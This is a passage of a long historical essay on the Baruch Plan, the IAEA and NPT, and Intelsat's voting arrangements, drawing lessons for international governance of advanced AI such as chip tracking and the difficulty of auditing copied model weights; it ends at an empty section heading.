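The delay in giving up the bombs, which accounts of the Baruch plan often treat as Baruch's main fault, was already in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the American side of the bargain as a "pinky promise" to disarm eventually, and that description fits the earlier report too. Baruch was slightly more definite, since he named the point at which bomb production would stop.

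### The Soviet reply, the Bikini tests and the vote

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Breaking the ban would be a crime against humanity, but each country would punish offenders under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that members kept the agreement. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the veto would remain.

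Washington could not accept this. American forces were shrinking fast, and planners saw the bomb as the main protection for Western Europe against a much larger Soviet army. If the United States had destroyed its bombs and Stalin had then secretly built some, only his own government could have penalized him.

At a closed meeting on 24 July, Gromyko rejected the Baruch Plan outright. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), a Russian account, stresses that the Authority would have decided by majority vote and that the majority was American. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that any controlling organisation would in reality probably be American. *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the transition.

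During the negotiations, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded one over a fleet of empty warships on 1 July, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, and the other underwater on 25 July, the day after Gromyko's rejection. The timing was probably not a threat aimed at the talks, because Truman had approved the tests in January, before he appointed Baruch, and Zaidi and Dafoe mention them as an example of rivalry between the armed services. But Truman had postponed the tests once so that members of Congress could attend, and he did not postpone them again for the negotiations.

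In August Truman also signed the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted the exchange of atomic information even with Britain, a partner in the wartime project. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, according to the editors of Bertrand Russell's papers. Britain, the closest American ally, supported the Baruch Plan in public but was unwilling to depend on American protection alone.

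Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov attacked the plan and Baruch personally at the General Assembly that autumn. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report containing the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote gave Baruch a diplomatic victory and confirmed the Soviet complaint about majorities. It had no practical effect, because the report needed action by the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Talks continued until 1949, and a much weaker atomic energy agency followed in 1957.

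### Was the offer sincere?

The case that the United States was sincere is strongest for the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that its drafters believed it could work. Baruch's version would still have put American atomic plants under international management and eliminated the American atomic arsenal. *The Baruch Plan*, an early-1970s study for Congress from the House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee on National Security, calls Baruch's proposal "an early, serious attempt" at control.

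Other historians think the United States was not negotiating sincerely. Shane Maddock, in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010), suggests that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope of agreement it had and was negotiating for propaganda. Albert Einstein complained in *Atomic War or Peace* (1947) that the United States had made "only a conditional proposal", on conditions that the Soviet Union was determined not to accept.

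The evidence about Baruch's team supports a weaker version of this charge. Historians largely conclude that the negotiators considered their terms the most the United States could safely offer, and that they preferred no agreement to a softer one because they expected to stay ahead for decades. They therefore had little reason to prevent a Soviet refusal, even if they did not hope for one. Groves's estimate that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb made a failed negotiation seem less serious. If Baruch had believed Bush and Conant's shorter 1944 forecast, he would have had to weigh one or two more years of monopoly against the arms race that would follow.

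A third group of historians, working with Soviet documents, doubts that American terms mattered much. David Holloway, Vladislav Zubok, and Campbell Craig with Sergey Radchenko write that Stalin committed himself to building a bomb after Hiroshima and opposed foreign inspection on Soviet soil. Craig and Radchenko argue that Moscow did not expect anyone to accept Gromyko's plan either, and proposed it partly for propaganda. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet papers, adds that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable.

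This is good evidence about the terms actually offered, but weaker evidence about better terms, which Stalin never had to consider. Gromyko was a participant recalling events long afterward, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. If Stalin would have refused any offer, that would explain why the plan failed, but it would not show that the American offer was sincere. And even if the Americans were cynical, a fairer offer might still have failed.

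Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would take the risks that the other required for an agreement. In 1982, Larry Gerber re-examined the Baruch Plan's place in the origins of the Cold War. Zaidi and Dafoe take a view similar to Bernstein's, calling the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each strong enough to produce it. The two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, the discovery of Soviet spies had alarmed the American public, and only the United States had the bomb. If the United States had paused bomb production during the talks, the sacrifice would have made its good faith more credible, but nobody can say how Stalin would have responded.

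### Lessons for AI and their limits

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from the episode that people in power will consider radical schemes when a technology frightens them enough. But much of the support is shallow. Truman and Baruch backed international control while it was popular and seemed safe, and dropped it when the Soviet Union became more aggressive. Some of the boldest proposals came from officials who were about to leave office. War Secretary Henry Stimson, for instance, had little left to lose when he urged a direct agreement with Moscow just before he retired.

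Monitoring detailed enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. A list of Soviet atomic plants for inspectors would also have been a list of targets for bombers, which is why American officers wanted to know where the plants were and the Soviet Union wanted to hide them. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty even in humanity's interest. That explanation is incomplete, because Baruch asked the two sides to give up very different things at different times. A Soviet government willing to surrender some sovereignty could still have objected to doing so first.

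AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that make control both harder and easier. Private companies build most AI, which is already used throughout the economy, whereas governments ran nearly all atomic work in 1946. A training run is harder to detect than a reactor or a test explosion. More bombs add little once a country can strike back after a nuclear attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which better AI stops adding much. But they judge that today's great powers know more about each other, and have less directly opposed interests, than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946. They also warn that the atomic talks are a single case, and that one different event might have changed the outcome. Zubok speculates, for example, that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

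### Russell's American-led confederation

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the United States should use its atomic monopoly to press the Soviet Union into an international authority. People still cite him as a pacifist who wanted to bomb Moscow, so his exact words matter. Russell began writing *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) three days after Hiroshima. He expected the monopoly to be short and the next war to destroy every large city. He thought civilization could survive only under "an international authority with the sole power to make the new bombs", which would hold all uranium and have its own armed forces. But he called this Utopian, because neither Washington nor Moscow would agree to it.

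Russell then described an alternative that he considered "less Utopian and less desirable". While its superiority lasted, the United States could insist on disarmament everywhere except at home and in countries that joined it in a close alliance and shared their military secrets. He thought that if "one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief". He did not expect this to happen, since "respect for international justice will prevent Washington from adopting this policy". Failing that, he openly accepted domination for the sake of safety, hoping that the winner of the next world war would establish "a peaceful hegemony over the rest of the globe".

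By October 1945 Russell was recommending a version of the plan. In the magazine *Cavalcade*, he proposed a confederation and would have given the Soviet Union time to consider joining. If it still refused, the conditions for "a justifiable war" would be met, and "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find". The Soviet Union could have remained socialist inside the confederation but would have lost the right to arm and make war on its own. Five American periodicals rejected another article by Russell (1946) on the subject before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it.

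Russell favoured threats because he thought Stalin had taken Hitler's place. He had supported appeasement in the 1930s and now thought it had encouraged Hitler, so he expected concessions to encourage Stalin. He thought firmness might make the Soviet government accept the Baruch Plan without war. Einstein also wanted a world government, but he would have invited the Soviet Union to join, gone ahead without it if it refused, and let it join later. The American diplomat George Kennan warned in 1947 that public threats could make it impossible for Soviet leaders to give way even when they wanted to. Blitz (2002) gives the most detailed defence of Russell among these accounts in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, but concedes that Russell never answered Kennan's argument.

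Blitz defends Russell by distinguishing a conditional threat from preventive war. A supporter of preventive war wants to attack because the enemy has refused or will one day be dangerous, whereas Russell wanted to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted control, and preferred that it accept. In private he sometimes went further. In a letter to his friend Gamel Brenan, which the Bertrand Russell Research Centre dates to 1 September 1945, he wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but called it "a thing which I should not dream of advocating". In May 1948 he told the psychiatrist Walter Marseille that war would be worthwhile even if it ruined Western Europe. "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established," he wrote, adding that he did not think the Russians would yield without war.

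Russell's most disputed text is a talk he gave at Westminster School in November 1948. Nigel Lawson, a pupil there who later became Britain's finance minister, recalled about fifty years later that Russell had called for a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe repeat this recollection, but the printed text differs from it. When asked about Britain's chances in another war, Russell named three possibilities "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a far more destructive war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear. Earlier in the talk, he had urged the West to become strong enough to convince the Russians that they could not win, which might prevent war altogether.

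Russell did set this condition, and Lawson's version omits it. But Russell sometimes doubted that the Soviet Union would meet it. In an April 1948 article he wrote that he expected a war, and he ranked an early American victory as the second-best outcome, after an agreed division of the world. His biographer Ronald Clark judged that he had come "perilously close" to advocating preventive war.

Russell later gave inconsistent accounts of his position. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille then released the 1948 letter, which the *Saturday Review* printed in 1954. When a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He then described a threat over the Baruch Plan and added that "you can't threaten unless you're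 prepared to have your bluff called". Later he claimed that he had made the suggestion only casually and, in his autobiography, that he "soon forgot" having made it. His many articles and speeches from 1945 to 1948 contradict this.

Clark and another biographer, Ray Monk, suspected a cover-up, while Blitz blames confusion and exasperation after years of the same accusation. Blitz argues persuasively that Russell's public policy was to threaten an attack, not to call for an immediate one. Yet Russell's remark about bluffing shows that this distinction would have given little comfort to Moscow, which could have avoided the attack only by joining.

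## The atomic energy agency and the non-proliferation treaty

By December 1953 the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, and the United States had lost the monopoly it held when it proposed the Baruch Plan. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the UN General Assembly, President Eisenhower (1953) proposed a smaller plan. Governments would give part of their uranium and fissile material (material that can fuel a bomb) to an international agency. The agency would guard it and distribute it for medicine, farming and electric power in countries short of energy.

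In the speech, Eisenhower offered technology and asked for almost no inspection in return. He even recommended the plan because it could start "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" that a worldwide inspection system would cause. Inspection became a condition for receiving the technology only with the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments negotiated between 1954 and 1956. A country that took material or equipment from the Agency had to promise not to use it for any military purpose and to let inspectors check.

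Eisenhower also hoped that contributions to the bank would shrink both superpowers' stocks until neither could launch a knock-out attack. David Fischer, in *Looking back*, counts this as the main one of four tasks Eisenhower had in mind for the Agency. When the Agency opened in 1957, none of the four was likely to be achieved soon.

### How the suppliers founded the Agency

Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov objected that the plan would spread bomb material around the world. An American diplomat later admitted that Molotov understood the technology better than the US secretary of state did. When the Soviets asked how Washington would prevent the spread, the Americans replied only that "ways could be found". Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the Agency's official history, recounts this exchange and describes similar doubts inside the US Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission's officials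 decided to go ahead anyway, partly because they expected that other suppliers, less concerned about bombs, would otherwise step in.

In May 1954 the United States told Moscow that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. It drafted the Statute with seven other countries, most of which it had invited because they produced uranium. The eight planned to invite everyone else once the agency existed. This was close to the go-it-alone power that Gruber describes, but a country that stayed out lost little. Such a country could buy a reactor from the United States, which had nuclear agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959, or from the Soviet Union, which did not require inspections.

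The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955 and promised 50 kg of uranium-235. It was one of twelve states, along with India, Brazil and Czechoslovakia, that finished drafting the agency's Statute in spring 1956. Eighty-two states then discussed the draft in New York, where any amendment needed a two-thirds majority. The Statute took effect on 29 July 1957.

The Agency's planned bank of nuclear material never operated on a serious scale. The United States offered it 5,000 kg of uranium-235, but many members of Congress preferred to supply countries directly so that the United States could choose who received its material. The Agency mostly provided training, experts and equipment instead. Countries that joined did receive nuclear technology, but largely from a supplier that could refuse them.

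### Who decides, and what inspectors can do

The Agency's Board of Governors holds most of the power. It approves inspection agreements and judges whether a state has broken one. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, can send the budget back but cannot rewrite it. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) explain in *Atoms for Peace* that a few countries with fissile material or large uranium resources would make most of the contributions. Those countries also wrote the early drafts.

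India proposed the formula for choosing the Board. The five countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" would hold seats while they stayed ahead, and so would the most advanced country in each region that had none of the five. Other members would elect ten governors, and producers of uranium and providers of technical help would share three seats, making 23 in all. The Board now has 35 members, and the top five have become a top ten that includes China. Each governor has one vote and none has a veto. In principle a country that falls behind loses its seat, but by Fischer's account South Africa was the only country assured of a regular place in 1956 that lost it in the next forty years.

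Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need in order to account for the material under inspection. They audit a plant's nuclear material roughly as accountants audit a warehouse. The amount missing is

M = B + R − S − E,

where B is the stock at the beginning of the period, R is what the plant received, S is what it shipped out and E is what inspectors find at the end. If a plant began with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg, shipped 30 kg and now holds 102 kg, then 8 kg is missing. The Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. Measurements are never exact, so inspectors also use seals and cameras.

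The Agency has much less power to punish. Its inspectors cannot force their way into a site. If the Board finds a violation, it reports the state to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board can also stop the Agency's help and demand the return of material, and the General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. The Security Council can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. The Soviet Union had proposed the clause on reporting to the Council, and Fischer points out that this clause restored the veto Baruch had tried to remove.

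### India's objection

A member country had to admit inspectors only if it took help from the Agency or asked for inspection, often because a supplier demanded it. Bechhoefer and Stein expected that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada, which already made fissile material, would probably never ask for help. Controls would therefore apply to countries that needed technology but not to those that already had it, including those with nuclear weapons.

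Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic programme, attacked the draft. He argued that inspecting natural uranium favoured countries with their own deposits, since only importers would have to account for it. The draft also extended inspection to material made from supplied fuel, and then to whatever came from that material, so a country that accepted help once might never be free of inspectors. Another clause let the Agency require a country to deposit plutonium it did not immediately need. Bhabha warned that this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate everyone who took the Agency's help.

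Several delegations called the controls neo-colonial. Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, finds that uranium producers and future recipients of aid often opposed each other as blocs, while American and Soviet negotiators sometimes got on strikingly well. For many of the states that joined, the important division was between suppliers and recipients.

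India won limits on inspectors' powers, but it did not win a requirement that powerful states admit them. The final statute limits the Agency's rights to what is "relevant to the project or arrangement". France and Switzerland worked out a compromise on plutonium. The adopted clause lets a country use plutonium for research and in reactors it specifies, and requires the Agency to promptly return any deposited surplus for the same purposes. Inspectors kept their rights over natural uranium and later generations of nuclear material.

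Bhabha's complaint about unequal treatment was accurate, but India also had a practical reason to make it. India planned to fuel its CIRUS reactor with natural uranium, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor.

### The treaty of 1968, article by article

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted together, extended inspection far beyond the projects the Agency helped. Governments began signing it in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, and a later test could not add a country to the list.

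Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them, but they may keep building their own. Under Article II, all other members give up nuclear weapons. Article III requires those members, but not the five, to accept IAEA inspection of all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whoever supplied it.

Besides the assurance that their neighbours will not build bombs either, members without nuclear weapons get two things in return for forgoing them. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits countries to help others develop it if they can. Article VI commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and appoints nobody to check compliance. In 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised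 that governments must also bring such negotiations to a conclusion, but its advisory opinion does not bind them.

A member can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Amending the treaty is much harder, because it requires a majority of all members, including all five weapon states and every member on the IAEA Board. India never signed, for much the same reason Bhabha gave in 1956.

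### Voluntary inspection and permanent extension

West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries worried that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose trade secrets while American competitors escaped both. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear sites to the IAEA, except those directly important to national security. The other four weapon states later made offers of their own.

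These offers rest on a clause that allows a state to request inspection of its own activities. Thailand proposed it at the 1956 conference, and Fischer thinks the United States encouraged the proposal. Some delegates found the idea absurd because no sane government would ask to be inspected. A weapon state lists the sites it is willing to open, and can remove sites from the list, while the IAEA chooses a few to inspect. Inspectors learn little about bombs because the military sites stay closed, and a country that may legally build weapons has no need to divert civilian material in secret. The offers still reduce the commercial unfairness and give inspectors experience in advanced plants.

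The NPT was due to last 25 years. In 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it permanently or for a limited period, which gave countries without nuclear weapons some bargaining power. They agreed without a vote to extend it indefinitely. In return, the weapon states accepted a stronger review process and a set of disarmament goals that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and the members called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Governments finished the test-ban treaty on time, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never taken effect. The Middle East still has no such zone. The countries without weapons had permanently given up their main source of bargaining power in exchange for promises that the weapon states could delay.

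### The suppliers' group and the exemption for India

India's 1974 nuclear test relied on a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States responded by bringing the main exporters together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members set guidelines for nuclear exports by consensus, without giving buyers a vote, and each government applies them through its own laws. In 1992 the group adopted a rule that Washington had long wanted. Except in sales to the five nuclear-weapon states, members would supply reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under IAEA inspection, a condition India did not meet.

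By 2005 the United States wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, and promised it nuclear trade. India agreed to separate its civilian and military programmes, to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. On 6 September 2008, after the United States pressed Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and other reluctant members hard, the group exempted India from the 1992 rule.

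The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, supported the deal because it brought more Indian reactors under inspection. Critics replied that imported fuel would let India save its own uranium for bombs, and that other countries had had to give up nuclear weapons to get the same trade. Two years later China justified selling more reactors to Pakistan by citing a contract signed before China joined the group. Any member could have blocked India's exemption, but only the United States could have obtained one for a friendly country against that much resistance. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it.

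### Did the bargain make countries safer?

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists nine today, the five recognized by the treaty plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

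It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused. Countries that do not want the bomb are the most likely to sign. West Germany and Japan also had American protection, and the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to abandon weapons programmes. Inspections also failed to reveal a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a treaty member, until after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites, but countries may decline to sign it. Even so, a government is more likely to forgo the bomb if it can check that its neighbours have done the same. The treaty gives it a way to do that, even if the weapon states act in bad faith.

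The five recognized nuclear-weapon states have kept their privilege for more than half a century. The world's arsenals fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, a figure Geo News takes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The United States and Russia own 90% of those. Their reductions followed the end of the Cold War and agreements between the two countries, not any decision by the treaty's other members. New START, the last treaty limiting both arsenals, expired in February 2026.

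The NPT probably protected many countries from nuclear-armed neighbours, and it also preserved the advantage of the states that wrote it. The unequal terms may have been necessary in 1968, since none of the five nuclear-weapon states would have disarmed to sign. That reason is a weaker excuse for making the terms permanent, which members agreed to do in 1995 in exchange for promises of progress on disarmament.

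### The treaty in 2026

The treaty's latest review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. It was the third in a row to fail, which had never happened before, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026). The United States and Israel had begun air strikes on Iran in February. Iran was still keeping inspectors out of sites that the United States had bombed in June 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Iran is a member of the treaty and had enriched uranium almost to weapons grade, though it says its programme is civilian.

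Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports, citing diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on criticising Iran in the final text. Iran refused and complained that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear facilities. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied, and the United States did so in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

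Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) concludes that these meetings should not focus on regional disputes. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talks about disarmament. The drafts support this second explanation. IPS News reports that the final version weakened much of the language on the nuclear states' duties, and Geo News reports that a direct call for American and Russian talks on replacing New START had disappeared. Agreement on Iran would have saved a document that placed few demands on the five nuclear-weapon states.

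The treaty stays in force without such documents, and its 191 members have not begun to leave. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original bargain.

### What carries over to AI

Some leading AI developers have called for an IAEA for AI. Advanced chips are the closest parallel to uranium, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should track them as they track fissile material. Chips are physical, few companies can make them, and five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so inspectors could find much of it in a small number of places. Smuggled chips would be harder to find. Inspectors would also need some way to check what a data centre was using its chips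 for, which they could not learn by counting them.

A trained model has no nuclear equivalent. If thieves take 8 kg of plutonium from a plant, an audit can reveal the loss, but if they copy a model's weights, the original stays where it was and an audit would find nothing missing. A nuclear-style inspectorate could watch for large training runs and check security at laboratories, but it could not account for every dangerous model.

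Nuclear programmes also move slowly. A country usually needs years to build the plants for a bomb, so an inspector who visits every few months may still give a useful warning. More than three and a half years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the IAEA Statute taking effect. AI rules that took as long to negotiate would arrive several model generations late. The NPT's cut-off date would also be hard to copy, because rankings of AI models change within months. The NPT relied on a clear fact that would not change, which was whether a country had exploded a bomb before 1967.

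State ownership made nuclear inspection easier to arrange, because a government that signed an agreement could usually admit inspectors itself. A government would need domestic laws to let foreign inspectors into private AI laboratories, although a company could also admit them by contract without waiting for a treaty.

Trading technology for inspection could work for AI, since many countries want access to models they cannot build. It would carry the danger Molotov saw in 1954, because the same model may help a hospital or an attacker. It might also leave the countries that join more dependent on their supplier than Atoms for Peace did. A country that bought a reactor had it on its own soil and could look for another source of fuel, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a foreign user in minutes.

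## Intelsat, and the plan to copy it for advanced AI

The countries with nuclear weapons have kept their treaty privileges for more than half a century, but the United States gave up much of a similar privilege in satellite communications within nine years. In 1964 it founded the consortium that became the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), with 61% of the votes. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped its share at 40%. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar recommend this history as a template for an American-led AI project in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI.

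### Why Washington wanted partners

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first astronaut in 1961, but the United States was ahead in satellites that relay telephone calls and television. President Kennedy announced a global network of them in May 1961, in the same speech where he promised a Moon landing.

AT&T, the telephone company, had told regulators in 1960 that it wanted to build such a system itself. It planned to use medium orbits, where satellites move across the sky and expensive ground stations are needed to track them. Most calls ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. Kennedy's government wanted to reach those countries before the Soviet Union did. It preferred high, synchronous orbits, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation and ground stations can be simpler. A later US Senate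 report gives another reason for the partnership: no company would bear the risk of a global system alone. Both accounts can be true if AT&T was willing to pay for the profitable routes but not for the rest of the world.

Congress passed the *Communications Satellite Act* in August 1962. It led to the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company. Telephone companies held half of its shares and the public held the other half. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

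MacAskill and Hadshar find that the United States committed to an international system before consulting any other government. It had the money and technology to go ahead, and Comsat ordered its first satellite before anyone signed an agreement. But a call to Paris needed a ground station in France, and the world body that allotted radio frequencies gave every country one vote. The United States therefore had only part of the go-it-alone power that Gruber describes.

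### Why Europe accepted an unequal start

Within a month of the Act, American officials had decided not to negotiate through the United Nations. They expected the Soviet Union to cause delays there and developing countries to demand equal votes. They expected the most resistance from European governments, which wanted to protect their colonial cable and radio networks.

The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. Europe had no rocket that could put communications satellites into high orbit until Ariane in 1979. The Europeans met three times in 1963 and decided to negotiate as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the bloc.

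Europe gained access to the technology, some influence over decisions and a promise to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans had reason to postpone the argument until they were stronger. By Forethought's account, American negotiators thought they had to make promises about the later agreement to get control over the first one, which they hoped to make last as long as possible.

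### The terms of 1964

The annex to the treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member a quota that set its share of the costs, its share of the satellites and its votes on the governing committee. Comsat's quota was 61.0%, so it would pay $122 million of the estimated $200 million cost. Fifteen European members shared 30.5%, including Britain's 8.4%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%. The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic, but they also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which enlarged the American share.

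A majority of votes cast was enough for ordinary decisions, so Comsat could settle them alone if enough members attended. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, user charges and Comsat's own fee, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held:

61.0 + 12.5 = 73.5.

The other members had 39 votes between them and could decide nothing without Comsat. Comsat, Canada, Japan and Australia together had 69.5 votes and needed at least four more from Europe to pass a decision. But if the committee failed for sixty days to agree on the satellites, budgets, contracts or launches for the first global network, the number of votes Comsat needed from other members fell from 12.5 to 8.5, exactly what Canada, Japan and Australia had. A united Europe could therefore delay those decisions for two months but could not stop them. A quorum also required only 8.5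 votes besides Comsat's, so the committee could meet even if every European member stayed away.

New members diluted everyone's quota in proportion, but newcomers together could receive at most 17%. The lowest the American share could fall through dilution was therefore

61.0% × (1 − 0.17) = 50.63%.

Forethought gives slightly lower figures (60.1% at the start and a floor of 50.5%), but the annex supports the higher ones. Dilution still had some effect. If newcomers took their full 17%, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia would fall to about 7.1%, and Comsat would need another partner even after sixty days.

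As manager, Comsat also drafted the budgets, recommended the satellites and chose the contractors, although the committee had to approve contracts above $500,000. In effect, Comsat wrote most of the plans on which it then cast 61 votes. When bids were comparable, it had to try to spread the work among member countries in proportion to their quotas. Members could use inventions from jointly funded contracts without paying royalties, except for inventions related to launchers.

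That exclusion mattered because a member could leave on three months' notice but could not easily replace what it lost. According to Forethought's timeline, a 1965 presidential memorandum prohibited US launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. For about 15 years, a European government that wanted its own communications satellite in high orbit had to ask a superpower to launch it.

### How the promised revision happened

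The 1964 treaty required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. The treaty set a target of 1 January 1970 for the new rules, but the old rules would continue until the new ones took effect, so delay favoured the United States.

The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969, when Intelsat had 67 members (COMSAT, 1969). Talks lasted more than two years. The breakthrough came when Japan and Australia, two of the countries that Washington had brought in to balance Europe, proposed a compromise. Governments could sign the permanent agreements from August 1971, and the new rules took effect in February 1973, three years late.

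The United States kept its promise, but under favourable conditions. It had expected its technical lead to shrink. It had also already used its early control to choose synchronous satellites and build a global network, which Intelsat completed in 1969. Its partners were becoming more capable too. France and Germany launched their own communications satellite, Symphonie, in 1974, although on an American rocket.

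### What changed in 1973

The main change was that ownership began to follow use. A paper in the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) had proposed regular adjustments to stop the two from drifting apart. The formula is in Intelsat's operating agreement, reprinted in the Republic of Cyprus' *Ν. 7(ΙΙΙ)/98* (1998). On 1 March each year, Intelsat would set the investment share of member *i* at

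sᵢ = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ),

where uᵢ is the member's average daily charges for using the satellites over the previous six months. No share could be below 0.05%. A member whose share rose paid those whose shares fell. If Intelsat's assets were worth $400 million, for example, a member that went from 3% to 5% would owe 2% of that, or $8 million. The American share would now decline automatically as other countries made more calls, without anyone having to reopen the treaty.

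Votes on the new Board of Governors depended on the part of each share that came from international calls and a few similar services. Under the text published by the Government of Malta, no governor could cast more than 40% of the total, and the other governors divided any excess equally. If the Board could not agree unanimously on an important question, approval required either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, however many votes they held.

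An American governor with 40% of the vote could block the first route alone, because the others had only 60%. To block the second, it needed three other governors to vote with it or abstain. The United States had lost its absolute veto and its power to decide ordinary matters alone. Intelsat also had two larger bodies, one of governments and one of the telecommunications operators that owned it. Both gave every member one vote, but the Board controlled satellites and budgets.

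By 1996, according to the congressional auditor GAO, Comsat held 19% of Intelsat, still the largest share.

| Period | American figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| August 1964 | 61.0% | Initial share of votes and ownership |
| 1964–1973 | 50.63% | Lowest share possible through dilution by newcomers |
| From February 1973 | 40% | Maximum share of Board votes |
| 1996 | 19% | Share of ownership |

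Comsat's share could also rise. Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* reports that it grew by about two percentage points in one year.

Comsat lost its management role more slowly. It became a contractor for six years, until 1979, while Intelsat built up its own staff under a director general whom the Board appointed and the assembly of governments confirmed. The headquarters stayed in Washington. Equipment contracts now went to the best bid in an open international competition. When bids were equally good, Intelsat had to choose in a way that encouraged worldwide competition, an aim that replaced the old one of sharing work by quota.

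### Intersputnik and the end of the arrangement

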